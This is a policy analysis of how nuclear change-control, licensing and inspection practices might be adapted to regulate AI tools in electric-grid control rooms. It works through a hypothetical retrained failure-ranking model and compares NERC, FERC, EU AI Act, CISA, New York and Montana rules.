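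Every reactor has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyzes what would happen in various accidents. Under 50.59, a "change" is a modification, addition or removal that affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how it does it, or the evaluation showing that it will work. The utility may make a change without the NRC's approval if the change doesn't require amending the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the license, and doesn't meet any of eight criteria. Most of these criteria concern whether the change would make an accident or malfunction more likely, more harmful or different in kind.

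The utility must keep a written explanation of why the change didn't need approval. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation. Inspectors can check whether the reasoning was sound.

The NRC published the current form of the test in the Federal Register (1999). Under the older wording, a change could need NRC review if it might increase the chance of an accident at all. The 1999 rule lets the utility proceed if the increase is no more than "minimal," so the NRC doesn't have to review thousands of trivial modifications.

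Grid utilities have no equivalent for AI tools, and they couldn't adopt the eight criteria yet, because the criteria compare a change with a safety analysis that the regulator has already accepted. Nobody has written one for the typical grid tool, so a utility would have no baseline for judging whether retraining caused more than a minimal increase in risk. Somebody would first have to describe what the tool is for, how it can fail, what happens when it does, and what evidence shows that the risk is acceptable.

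### A retrained model goes through the screen

Suppose a utility has done that work for a model that ranks possible equipment failures by how dangerous they are. The control center has a list of 5,000 possible failures, including single lines, single generators, and some pairs of these. It can't simulate them all every five minutes, so the model picks the 200 that look most dangerous, and ordinary software simulates those in full. If the model leaves out a dangerous failure, operators may get a report that the grid is safe when it isn't.

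Several wind farms have since connected to the network, and the vendor retrains the model to account for them. Retraining changes only the model's learned numbers, not the code, the inputs or the format of the list.

Retraining a model is clearly a change as 50.59 defines one. The model keeps the same function but performs it differently, and the old test results come from the model the utility is about to replace. The definition is already useful, because a utility that treated retraining as routine maintenance might never begin the screen.

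The next question is whether retraining the AI changes the operating limits. If the original approval required the utility to simulate at least 200 failures every five minutes, always including 50 that its engineers had chosen by hand, anyone can confirm in a few minutes that retraining changes neither requirement.

The eight criteria are harder. The numbers in the table are hypothetical, and the wording of the criteria is shortened.

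| 50.59 criterion | Version for the ranking model | Can the utility answer? |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent accidents | Will blackouts from missed failures become more likely? | Roughly, from tests |
| More likely malfunctions | Will the model miss more dangerous failures? | Yes, for conditions it has tested |
| Worse accidents | Will those blackouts be larger? | Mostly, from simulations |
| Worse malfunctions | Will the failures it misses be more serious ones? | Mostly, from simulations |
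| A different type of accident | Could it contribute to a blackout nobody analyzed? | No |
| A malfunction with a different result | Could it go wrong in a new way? | Only for its output |
| A limit on a barrier around radioactive material | Will it change a limit on voltage or line loading? | Yes |
| A different method of evaluation | Has anyone changed how the model is tested? | Yes |

The utility tests both models on 4,000 dangerous failures from past network conditions. The approved model missed 12 (0.3%) and the retrained model missed 10 (0.25%). On that evidence, malfunctions have become slightly less likely.

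But 200 of the test cases come from storms. The old model missed one of these and the new model misses five, so the miss rate in storms has risen from 0.5% to 2.5%. If such a failure happens in a storm once every ten years and causes a blackout whenever the model misses it, the expected interval between these blackouts falls from 2,000 years to 400. That is a fivefold increase in risk, which is more than minimal.

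The difference may also be due to chance. If two equally good models missed six storm cases between them, the misses would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. By the rule of thumb for trials with no failures, the utility would need about 600 storm cases with no misses to be confident that the new model's miss rate is below 0.5%. It has 200, so it would have to generate more in a simulator.

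These questions therefore still make sense for a learned model, but the utility can answer them only by measuring the model's performance. An engineer who replaces a valve can often reason from the design that the new one is no more likely to stick, but nobody can tell from the changed numbers in the retrained model that storms will be a problem.

The questions about consequences are easier to answer because they depend mostly on the network. The utility can simulate each failure the new model missed and see how many customers would lose power. The five storm cases matter much less if they involve small lines than if they involve the main line into a city.

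The screen fails on the criteria about new types of accident and new kinds of malfunction. For a pump, engineers can list the parts, work out how each might fail, and show that a replacement adds no new ways to fail. The retrained model might have learned to rely on a sensor that behaves normally in every test but strangely in an ice storm. Tests could reveal this if they happened to include the right conditions, but no number of successful tests would prove that the model has no such dependence, so an honest evaluator couldn't answer "no" to these criteria.

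Under 50.59, the utility may proceed without approval only if the change meets none of the criteria. An evaluator who can never rule out a new malfunction would have to either guess that the answer is "no" or send every retrained model to the regulator, which would bring back the expensive monthly review that a screen is supposed to avoid.

The utility can partly avoid this problem by asking the question about the tool's output instead of its internal workings. The ranking model can go wrong in only four ways: it can leave out a dangerous failure, include harmless ones, produce a list that the software can't read, or take too long. Retraining can't add to these, because the model has no way to open a breaker or change a setting. If the original safety analysis covered all four, the utility can reasonably say that a malfunction won't have a new result, even though it might have a new cause.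 This argument would be much weaker for a model that operates equipment, and it would hardly work for a chatbot that can give any advice in any words.

The criterion about fission product barriers needs a substitute, and the grid's limits on voltage and line loading are a simple one. They do a similar job, and the ranking model doesn't set them. One difference is that some grid limits change from hour to hour with conditions, so the utility would have to check that the model still receives the current ones.

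Under the last criterion, a nuclear utility may not switch to a different method of analysis unless the NRC has approved that method for the purpose, and may change part of the existing method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same. The same rule for AI would stop a vendor from dropping the storm cases that its new model handles poorly, or from training on the test data and then reporting a better score.

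Some regulators might go further and treat the ranking model itself as a method of evaluation, since operators use it to judge whether the network is secure. The utility would then have to show that the new list is essentially the same as the old one or errs on the safe side. It could run both versions for a month and simulate every failure that either one picks. If the two lists share 180 of their 200 entries, each cycle would need 220 simulations instead of 200, a small increase that would protect the network during the trial. Simulating all 5,000 failures overnight, for a few of that day's network conditions, would reveal dangerous ones that both versions missed.

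A screen for learned models could therefore work if the regulator approved the tests and limits in advance. The utility could then install any new version that passed the tests, including separate tests for storms and heat waves, and ran safely beside the old version for a month. It would need approval to change the model's inputs, what the model is allowed to do, or the tests themselves. In this example, the retrained model would fail the storm test and go back to the vendor without the regulator having to review it.

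The reporting schedule would also have to change. With a new version every month and a report only every 24 months, the regulator might not learn about the first version until 23 others had replaced it.

Nuclear change control is moving toward measured risk. In June 2026 the NRC announced a guide that accepts a "risk-informed" process as an alternative to the 50.59 criteria (Federal Register, 2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out that process in a guide for plants that base their safety case on a newer method of estimating risk (NEI, 2024). The NRC has also proposed a broader package of rules that would change 50.59. According to Power Magazine, the package would replace some qualitative safety tests with thresholds backed by data.

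Thresholds would suit a learned model better than questions about its design. But applying them requires a believable estimate of how often the model fails, and the utility may not have one for rare conditions.

### Licenses tied to a person and a place

A NERC certificate, unlike a reactor operator's license, isn't tied to one site. There's a reasonable argument for tying an operator's permission to use an AI tool to a particular network, because the tool's weaknesses may differ between networks, and an operator who moves should learn how they differ.

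A government license would be a clumsy way to certify an operator's skill with the tool, because the tool might change several times before the operator's next exam. The license would then cover a version that no longer exists. Employers could check their own operators on the current version much faster. They would need to record the result and let auditors see it, which PER-005 already comes close to requiring. If an operator moved to another control center, the new employer would repeat the check.

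Few people, if any, seem to advocate site-specific federal licenses for the users of grid AI. Grid companies would almost certainly oppose such licenses, which would make it harder to move staff between control rooms in an emergency.

### Resident inspectors

NRC inspectors work at the plant every day, so they can walk through it, talk to staff and look at equipment. Grid companies get periodic audits instead. Apt and colleagues supported the plan for audits every three years but thought they might be more frequent.

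An inspector in a control room would learn something about the crew's habits, such as whether anyone ever rejects the tool's advice, but would have to check the logs to find the model's mistakes. A remote inspector could search the logs of 20 control centers for rejected recommendations, late outputs and unrecorded versions. Remote inspection would need fewer people and might find more problems. However, it would create another connection to sensitive grid data. This is a serious objection, and utilities would probably rather send inspectors copies of records than give them live access.

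A regulator that did this would have to decide which findings matter, a question the NRC is still struggling with after decades of practice. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the agency recently gave its inspectors numerical thresholds for deciding when a problem is more than minor, partly to make their decisions more consistent. Grid inspectors would need something similar from the start. A missing version number could be minor for a maintenance tool but probably isn't for a tool that several control centers use to judge security.

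### Prior approval of every system

Supporters of strict rules sometimes speak as if nuclear regulators approve everything in advance. They don't, as 50.59 shows.

A rule that required prior approval for every AI tool on the grid would therefore be stricter than nuclear regulation. A utility would need permission to use AI to rank its transformers for maintenance, while a nuclear plant could introduce a similar tool for equipment unrelated to safety without asking the NRC. The cost objection is strongest here, and the nuclear example supports it.

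Prior approval still makes sense for the most consequential tools, which are closer to a reactor's protection system than to its maintenance software.

The ratings of fit in this table are the author's.

| Practice | Grid counterpart | Fit for grid AI | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training built from the job | PER-005 | Good, if training follows changes in the tool | Training may not cure automation bias |
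| Simulator exams | Simulation training at some companies, with no exam | Good | Takes operators off shift |
| Repeat-back communication | COM-002-4 | Limited; catches misheard commands but not bad advice | People confirm out of habit |
| Failure and near-miss reports | Event sharing among companies | Good, if rejected advice counts as an event | Confidentiality and fear of penalties |
| Peer review | North American Transmission Forum | Good for how people use a tool, weak for the model itself | Voluntary, and vendors guard their secrets |
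| Graded approach by autonomy | None for AI tools | Good when combined with possible harm | Disputes over categories |
| Version and data tracking | NERC's 2024 advice | Very good | Vendors may not preserve old models |
| Independent verification | Varies by company | Good where software can check each result | Too few qualified people |
| 50.59-style change screening | None for AI tools | Partial; needs agreed tests in place of design arguments | Nobody can rule out new malfunctions |
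| Site-specific personal licenses | NERC certificate, valid in many control rooms | Poor; employer checks are faster | Soon out of date, and staff can't move easily |
| Resident inspectors | Periodic audits | Poor on site, better through records | Cost and data security |
| Prior approval of every system | None | Poor, except for the most consequential tools | Stricter than nuclear practice |

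## Who could impose such a license, and what rules already exist?

Some agency would need the legal power to grant or refuse prior approval, even if only the most consequential tools required it. The NRC has that power over reactors, but no US agency has it over the software in grid control rooms. FERC and NERC could probably come fairly close to requiring such approval under existing law.

### Two kinds of legal power

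The NRC gets its power to license plants and operators from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The agency writes its own rules after public comment and decides each application itself.

FERC's power over reliability comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005. NERC drafts reliability standards, the industry votes on them, NERC's board adopts them, and FERC approves them or sends them back. If NERC has neglected a subject, FERC can order it to submit a standard and set a deadline, but NERC still chooses the wording.

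Utilities vote on the NERC standards they will have to follow, which reactor owners can't do with the NRC's Part 55. If FERC has ordered a standard, utilities can't block it forever, because NERC's rules let its board bypass a failed ballot.

Once FERC approves a standard, it is mandatory. NERC and its regional organizations audit companies and can fine them, and FERC can also impose fines. The maximum fine is more than $1 million a day for each violation.

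### What section 215 could support

In April 2024, NERC responded to a Department of Energy request for information about AI. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* quotes the legal definition of the bulk power system, which includes the "control systems necessary for operating" the transmission network. A learned controller that opened lines or adjusted voltage would easily fit that definition.

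A tool that only gives advice is a harder case, but reliability standards can cover more than equipment. PER-003, the rule on operator certificates, restricts whom a company may put at the control desk. NERC could write a similar standard for software. Utilities would then face something much like a license requirement, because they couldn't use certain kinds of AI tool in real-time operations until the tool had passed specified tests.

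Under its Rules of Procedure, NERC also certifies reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities before they take on those roles. A major change to a control center's main computer system can lead to a new review. Asking those reviewers to look at AI tools as well would be a much smaller step than setting up a licensing office.

The main legal obstacle is that Section 215 doesn't cover AI vendors. It applies to the owners, operators and users of the bulk power system, and selling software to a utility doesn't make a company one of them. When FERC ordered NERC to write a supply chain security standard in 2016 (Order No. 829), it specified that the standard should not directly impose obligations on suppliers. Under a standard for AI, NERC could therefore penalize a utility for using an untested model, but it couldn't make the vendor reveal its training data or preserve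 an old version. The utility would have to negotiate those terms in its contract, and a small utility may not have enough bargaining power.

A nuclear-style license would almost certainly need a new statute. Section 215 doesn't authorize FERC to license a program, its vendor or the person who uses it. The section also excludes local distribution and doesn't apply to Alaska or Hawaii. A NERC testing standard seems consistent with the law's wording, but no court appears to have decided how far section 215 extends to software. A company that objected to a strict standard could sue.

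### The July 2026 order on data centers

FERC recently used its power to order a standard in its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). The order concerns the electricity that data centers use, including those that run AI. It does not address AI in control rooms, but it shows how fast the process can move.

The order of July 16, 2026 gave NERC until December 31 to file its first standards for "computational loads," and until March 1, 2027 to submit a plan for later ones. NERC had already documented several disturbances that such loads caused or contributed to. Six days after the order, data centers using nearly 3.9 gigawatts in PJM's region unexpectedly switched to their own generators during a routine transmission disturbance. PJM (2026) called it the largest such transfer in its history.

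NERC revised its draft in August, replacing one category of registered company with two, an owner and an operator, and raising the size thresholds (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). By mid-October the standards had passed their final industry ballot (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC sent FERC a proposal in November, well before the deadline (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

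NERC went from an order to a successful ballot in three months, which is very fast, but it had a head start. Its standards committee had authorized the project on March 18, and two days later NERC told FERC that it intended to file by the end of the year. FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines," so it made that target binding.

The process can be much slower. FERC issued its supply chain order in July 2016, and the resulting standard, CIP-013, didn't take effect until October 2020. AI tools currently look more like that case because NERC has no draft standard to speed up and nobody has documented a series of grid disturbances caused by AI advice.

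The data center standards also show the limits of section 215. A technology company may have to register with NERC because its data center draws so much power, but section 215 wouldn't make the company answerable to NERC for a switching tool it sold to a control room.

As of early December 2026, neither NERC nor FERC appears to have proposed or ordered a mandatory standard for AI tools in control rooms. In its 2024 comments, NERC listed possible uses such as voltage control, restoring power after an outage, and protection settings that adapt automatically, but it didn't propose a standard for any of them. NERC called the list a preliminary view and noted that AI had generated some of the information behind it.

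### The alternatives to a license

Several other sets of rules already apply to AI on the grid, or soon will. The table compares them with a nuclear-style license.

| Model | What is checked | By whom | Before or after use | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style license | The tool's design, test results and expected failures | A government regulator | Before, then during use | Refusal or loss of the license; fines |
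| NERC's cybersecurity standards | Access, security and changes on the computers they cover | The utility, then NERC's auditors | Mostly after | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, data, accuracy, records and human oversight | Mostly the vendor itself | Before sale, then during use | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| US and allied agencies' guidance | Whether AI suits the job, and how people test and oversee it | The owner or operator | Both | None |
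| New York's order | An inventory of AI uses and the policies that govern them | The state utility commission | After | None specific to AI |
| Montana's law | A written risk management policy | Nobody named | After | None named |
| NERC's advice on AI | Model versions, data, training and the operator's role | The utility | Both | None |

### NERC's cybersecurity standards

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards have a large practical advantage over a license because they are already mandatory. Utilities have staff who know them, and auditors know how to check compliance.

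Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) explains how several of NERC's CIP standards could apply to AI. CIP-002 requires a utility to identify and categorize its important grid computers, so it would be a natural place to record AI tools. Under CIP-004, a utility might ask whether a program could inherit a user's access rights. Under CIP-007, it might ask whether its logs are good enough to reconstruct what an AI agent did. CIP-010 covers changes to a system's configuration. These applications to AI are the consultancy's suggestions, not NERC requirements, and the firm sells this kind of advice.

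A tool that only advises people may be exempt from all of this. In the February Energy Central post, Alrich exempts such tools because, he says, they don't affect the grid within 15 minutes.

The 15-minute test comes from NERC's definition of the computers that the standards cover, which are roughly those whose failure or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. Alrich's reading works well for a tool that ranks transformers for maintenance, but it is less convincing for a switching tool that an operator uses in an emergency. If the operator accepts a bad recommendation after ten seconds, the wrong line could be open well within 15 minutes. The definition has no general exception for systems that act through a person. Control room alarm systems also mostly inform people, yet utilities generally treat them as covered.

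Still, Alrich knows these standards well, and a utility could reasonably adopt the same reading until NERC clarifies the point. That reading gives utilities a reason to call a tool "advisory" even if operators accept nearly all its recommendations. NERC could fix this without a new statute, for example by stating that the 15 minutes include the time an operator normally takes to act on the advice.

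Bringing more tools under CIP would still leave a gap. Ampyx Cyber points out that a vendor's model update can change a tool's behavior without affecting the configuration record that CIP-010 requires. Suppose the switching tool runs on the vendor's computers and the utility has only a small program that displays the results. When the vendor retrains the model, the display program stays the same, so the utility's records show no change even though the recommendations are different.

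Even a perfectly secure tool with complete change records could still recommend the wrong line.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a license. It classifies AI as "high-risk" if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Before selling such a system, the vendor must set up risk management, check the quality of its training data, prepare technical documents, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. The utility must then keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to supervise the system.

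Unlike section 215, the Act applies directly to vendors. This is its biggest advantage over any standard NERC could write, because the vendor knows how it trained the model and can change it.

The Act also handles retraining fairly sensibly. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the vendor planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is similar to the adapted version of 50.59 for retrained models.

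The main difference from nuclear licensing is that, for electricity supply, the Act lets vendors assess their own systems without an outside body. Authorities can investigate later and impose large fines, but no regulator has to accept the evidence before a control room uses the tool. This keeps the process cheap and avoids a queue of monthly reviews, but it leaves the first judgment to a company with a financial interest in the sale.

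It isn't clear which grid tools the Act covers. Its introductory text, as adopted in 2024, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A tool that shuts down overheating equipment probably qualifies, while a demand forecast probably doesn't. A switching adviser might qualify because it helps keep lines within their limits, or might not because its main purpose may be to save money. The same uncertainty applies to the tool that reports whether the network is secure, where a mistake could be much more serious.

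These duties haven't started, so nobody can say yet how well the system works for the grid. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Tools already in service on that date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a European utility could run an older model for years without meeting the requirements.

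The Act doesn't apply to a tool sold only in the United States. But a vendor that also sells the tool in Europe will have to prepare the documents, and a US utility could ask for a copy before buying.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work with its Australian counterpart. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, so the advice covers much more than power grids.

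Cyber Compliance Watch summarizes its four principles: companies should understand the risks AI creates for industrial equipment, consider carefully whether to use AI for a given job, set up governance that includes continuous testing, and keep people overseeing the AI. They should also include AI in their incident response plans.

One argument for this guidance over a license is that it covers problems a single exam before installation would probably miss. CISA warns that a model of an industrial process can drift over time and that AI can lead to a plant's safety procedures being bypassed. Continuous testing should have a better chance of finding these problems. The agencies can also revise their advice without an industry ballot or an act of Congress, which is useful when the technology changes every few months.

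But the guidance is voluntary, and no one checks whether utilities follow it. A careful company will get good questions to ask from it, while one that wants to install a tool quickly can ignore it without penalty, at least until something goes wrong and a regulator or court asks what precautions the company took.

### New York's inventory

New York's regulators have started with the simpler task of finding out what AI utilities are using. The audit that Walton reported in September began with a September 17, 2026 order from the state's Public Service Commission. Electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days to submit an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, so the first inventories were due in mid-November. Utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with "commonly accepted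 AI Governance frameworks." Reports will then be due twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

There is a good case for asking utilities to inventory their AI tools before any licensing, because a regulator can't sort tools by the harm they could do without knowing what they are. Most of the examples made public so far are far from active control. They include predicting outages, analyzing drone images of vegetation, inspecting equipment and serving customers. If the inventories confirm this pattern, a strict licensing system for every tool would be hard to justify. The inventories would also be worthwhile if they revealed a learned controller that nobody outside the utility knew about.

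The order's definition of AI includes tools that only make recommendations, so it avoids the gap that the CIP standards have under Alrich's reading. But an inventory doesn't stop a utility from using a bad tool. General governance frameworks can show whether someone is responsible for a model but are much less helpful for judging whether the model misses dangerous failures during storms.

The inventories may also leave out the most important control room, because the commission's order covers utilities. The New York Independent System Operator, a separate organization regulated by FERC, directs the state's high-voltage network.

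New York has more legal room than other states to go beyond NERC's standards. Section 215 lets any state protect the reliability of its electric service, provided its rules don't conflict with those standards. New York alone has an exception that lets it set rules for greater reliability within the state, as long as they don't reduce reliability elsewhere. A New York testing requirement for grid AI would therefore be more likely to survive a conflict with a NERC standard than the same rule in another state.

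### Montana's risk policy

Montana's law is much weaker. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system." The policy must consider a recognized framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law.

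This has some advantages over a license. It costs little, delays nothing, and makes a company write down how it manages the risk. It also applies to whoever uses the system, so a utility can't avoid the duty by saying the vendor is responsible.

Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a utility could put an untested model in charge of a power plant before formally considering the risks. The act requires a risk policy but sets no deadline for it, names no agency to read it and sets no penalty for failing to write it.

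The exemptions are also broad. A system is critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define. The act also exempts tools that give information or recommendations in natural language if they are subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits unlawful content. A chatbot that advises grid operators which line to open could qualify, and the policy wouldn't stop it from recommending the wrong line, since that isn't illegal.

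MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time." Legislators removed this requirement before the governor signed the bill in April 2025. It was probably the most useful part of the bill for the grid, although human control would be too slow in some emergencies.

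The rest of the act would make state licensing difficult. It allows the state to restrict the private use of computing only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. MultiState notes that courts apply this standard to laws that limit free speech, and that governments find it very hard to meet. Montana could argue that preventing blackouts is a compelling interest, but it would also have to show that nothing less restrictive than a license would work. The act doesn't override federal law, so a federal license would still apply in Montana.

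### NERC's voluntary advice

NERC's 2024 advice on AI is the only one of these alternatives written specifically for grid operators. It covers simulators, version records and the operator's final say, and a utility can follow it without waiting for a regulator. It is also easier to change than a standard, which matters because nobody yet knows which tests predict a model's performance in a control room.

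NERC's auditors can't penalize a company for ignoring the advice, and there is little public information about how many companies follow it. In comments to the Department of Energy, NERC also describes AI as a way for less experienced operators to do the work of more senior ones. That could ease a shortage of skilled staff, but those operators would be the least able to notice a bad recommendation from the AI.

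FERC could order NERC to turn parts of the advice into a mandatory standard without waiting for Congress to act. The data center project took about eight months from the standards committee's authorization to the November filing. If NERC authorized a similar project for AI tools in January 2027 and worked at the same speed, FERC would receive a proposal in September, about three months before the European duties begin. FERC would then have to approve it, and utilities would need time to comply. The AI project would probably take longer than the data center one, because somebody would first have to decide what a tool must do to pass.
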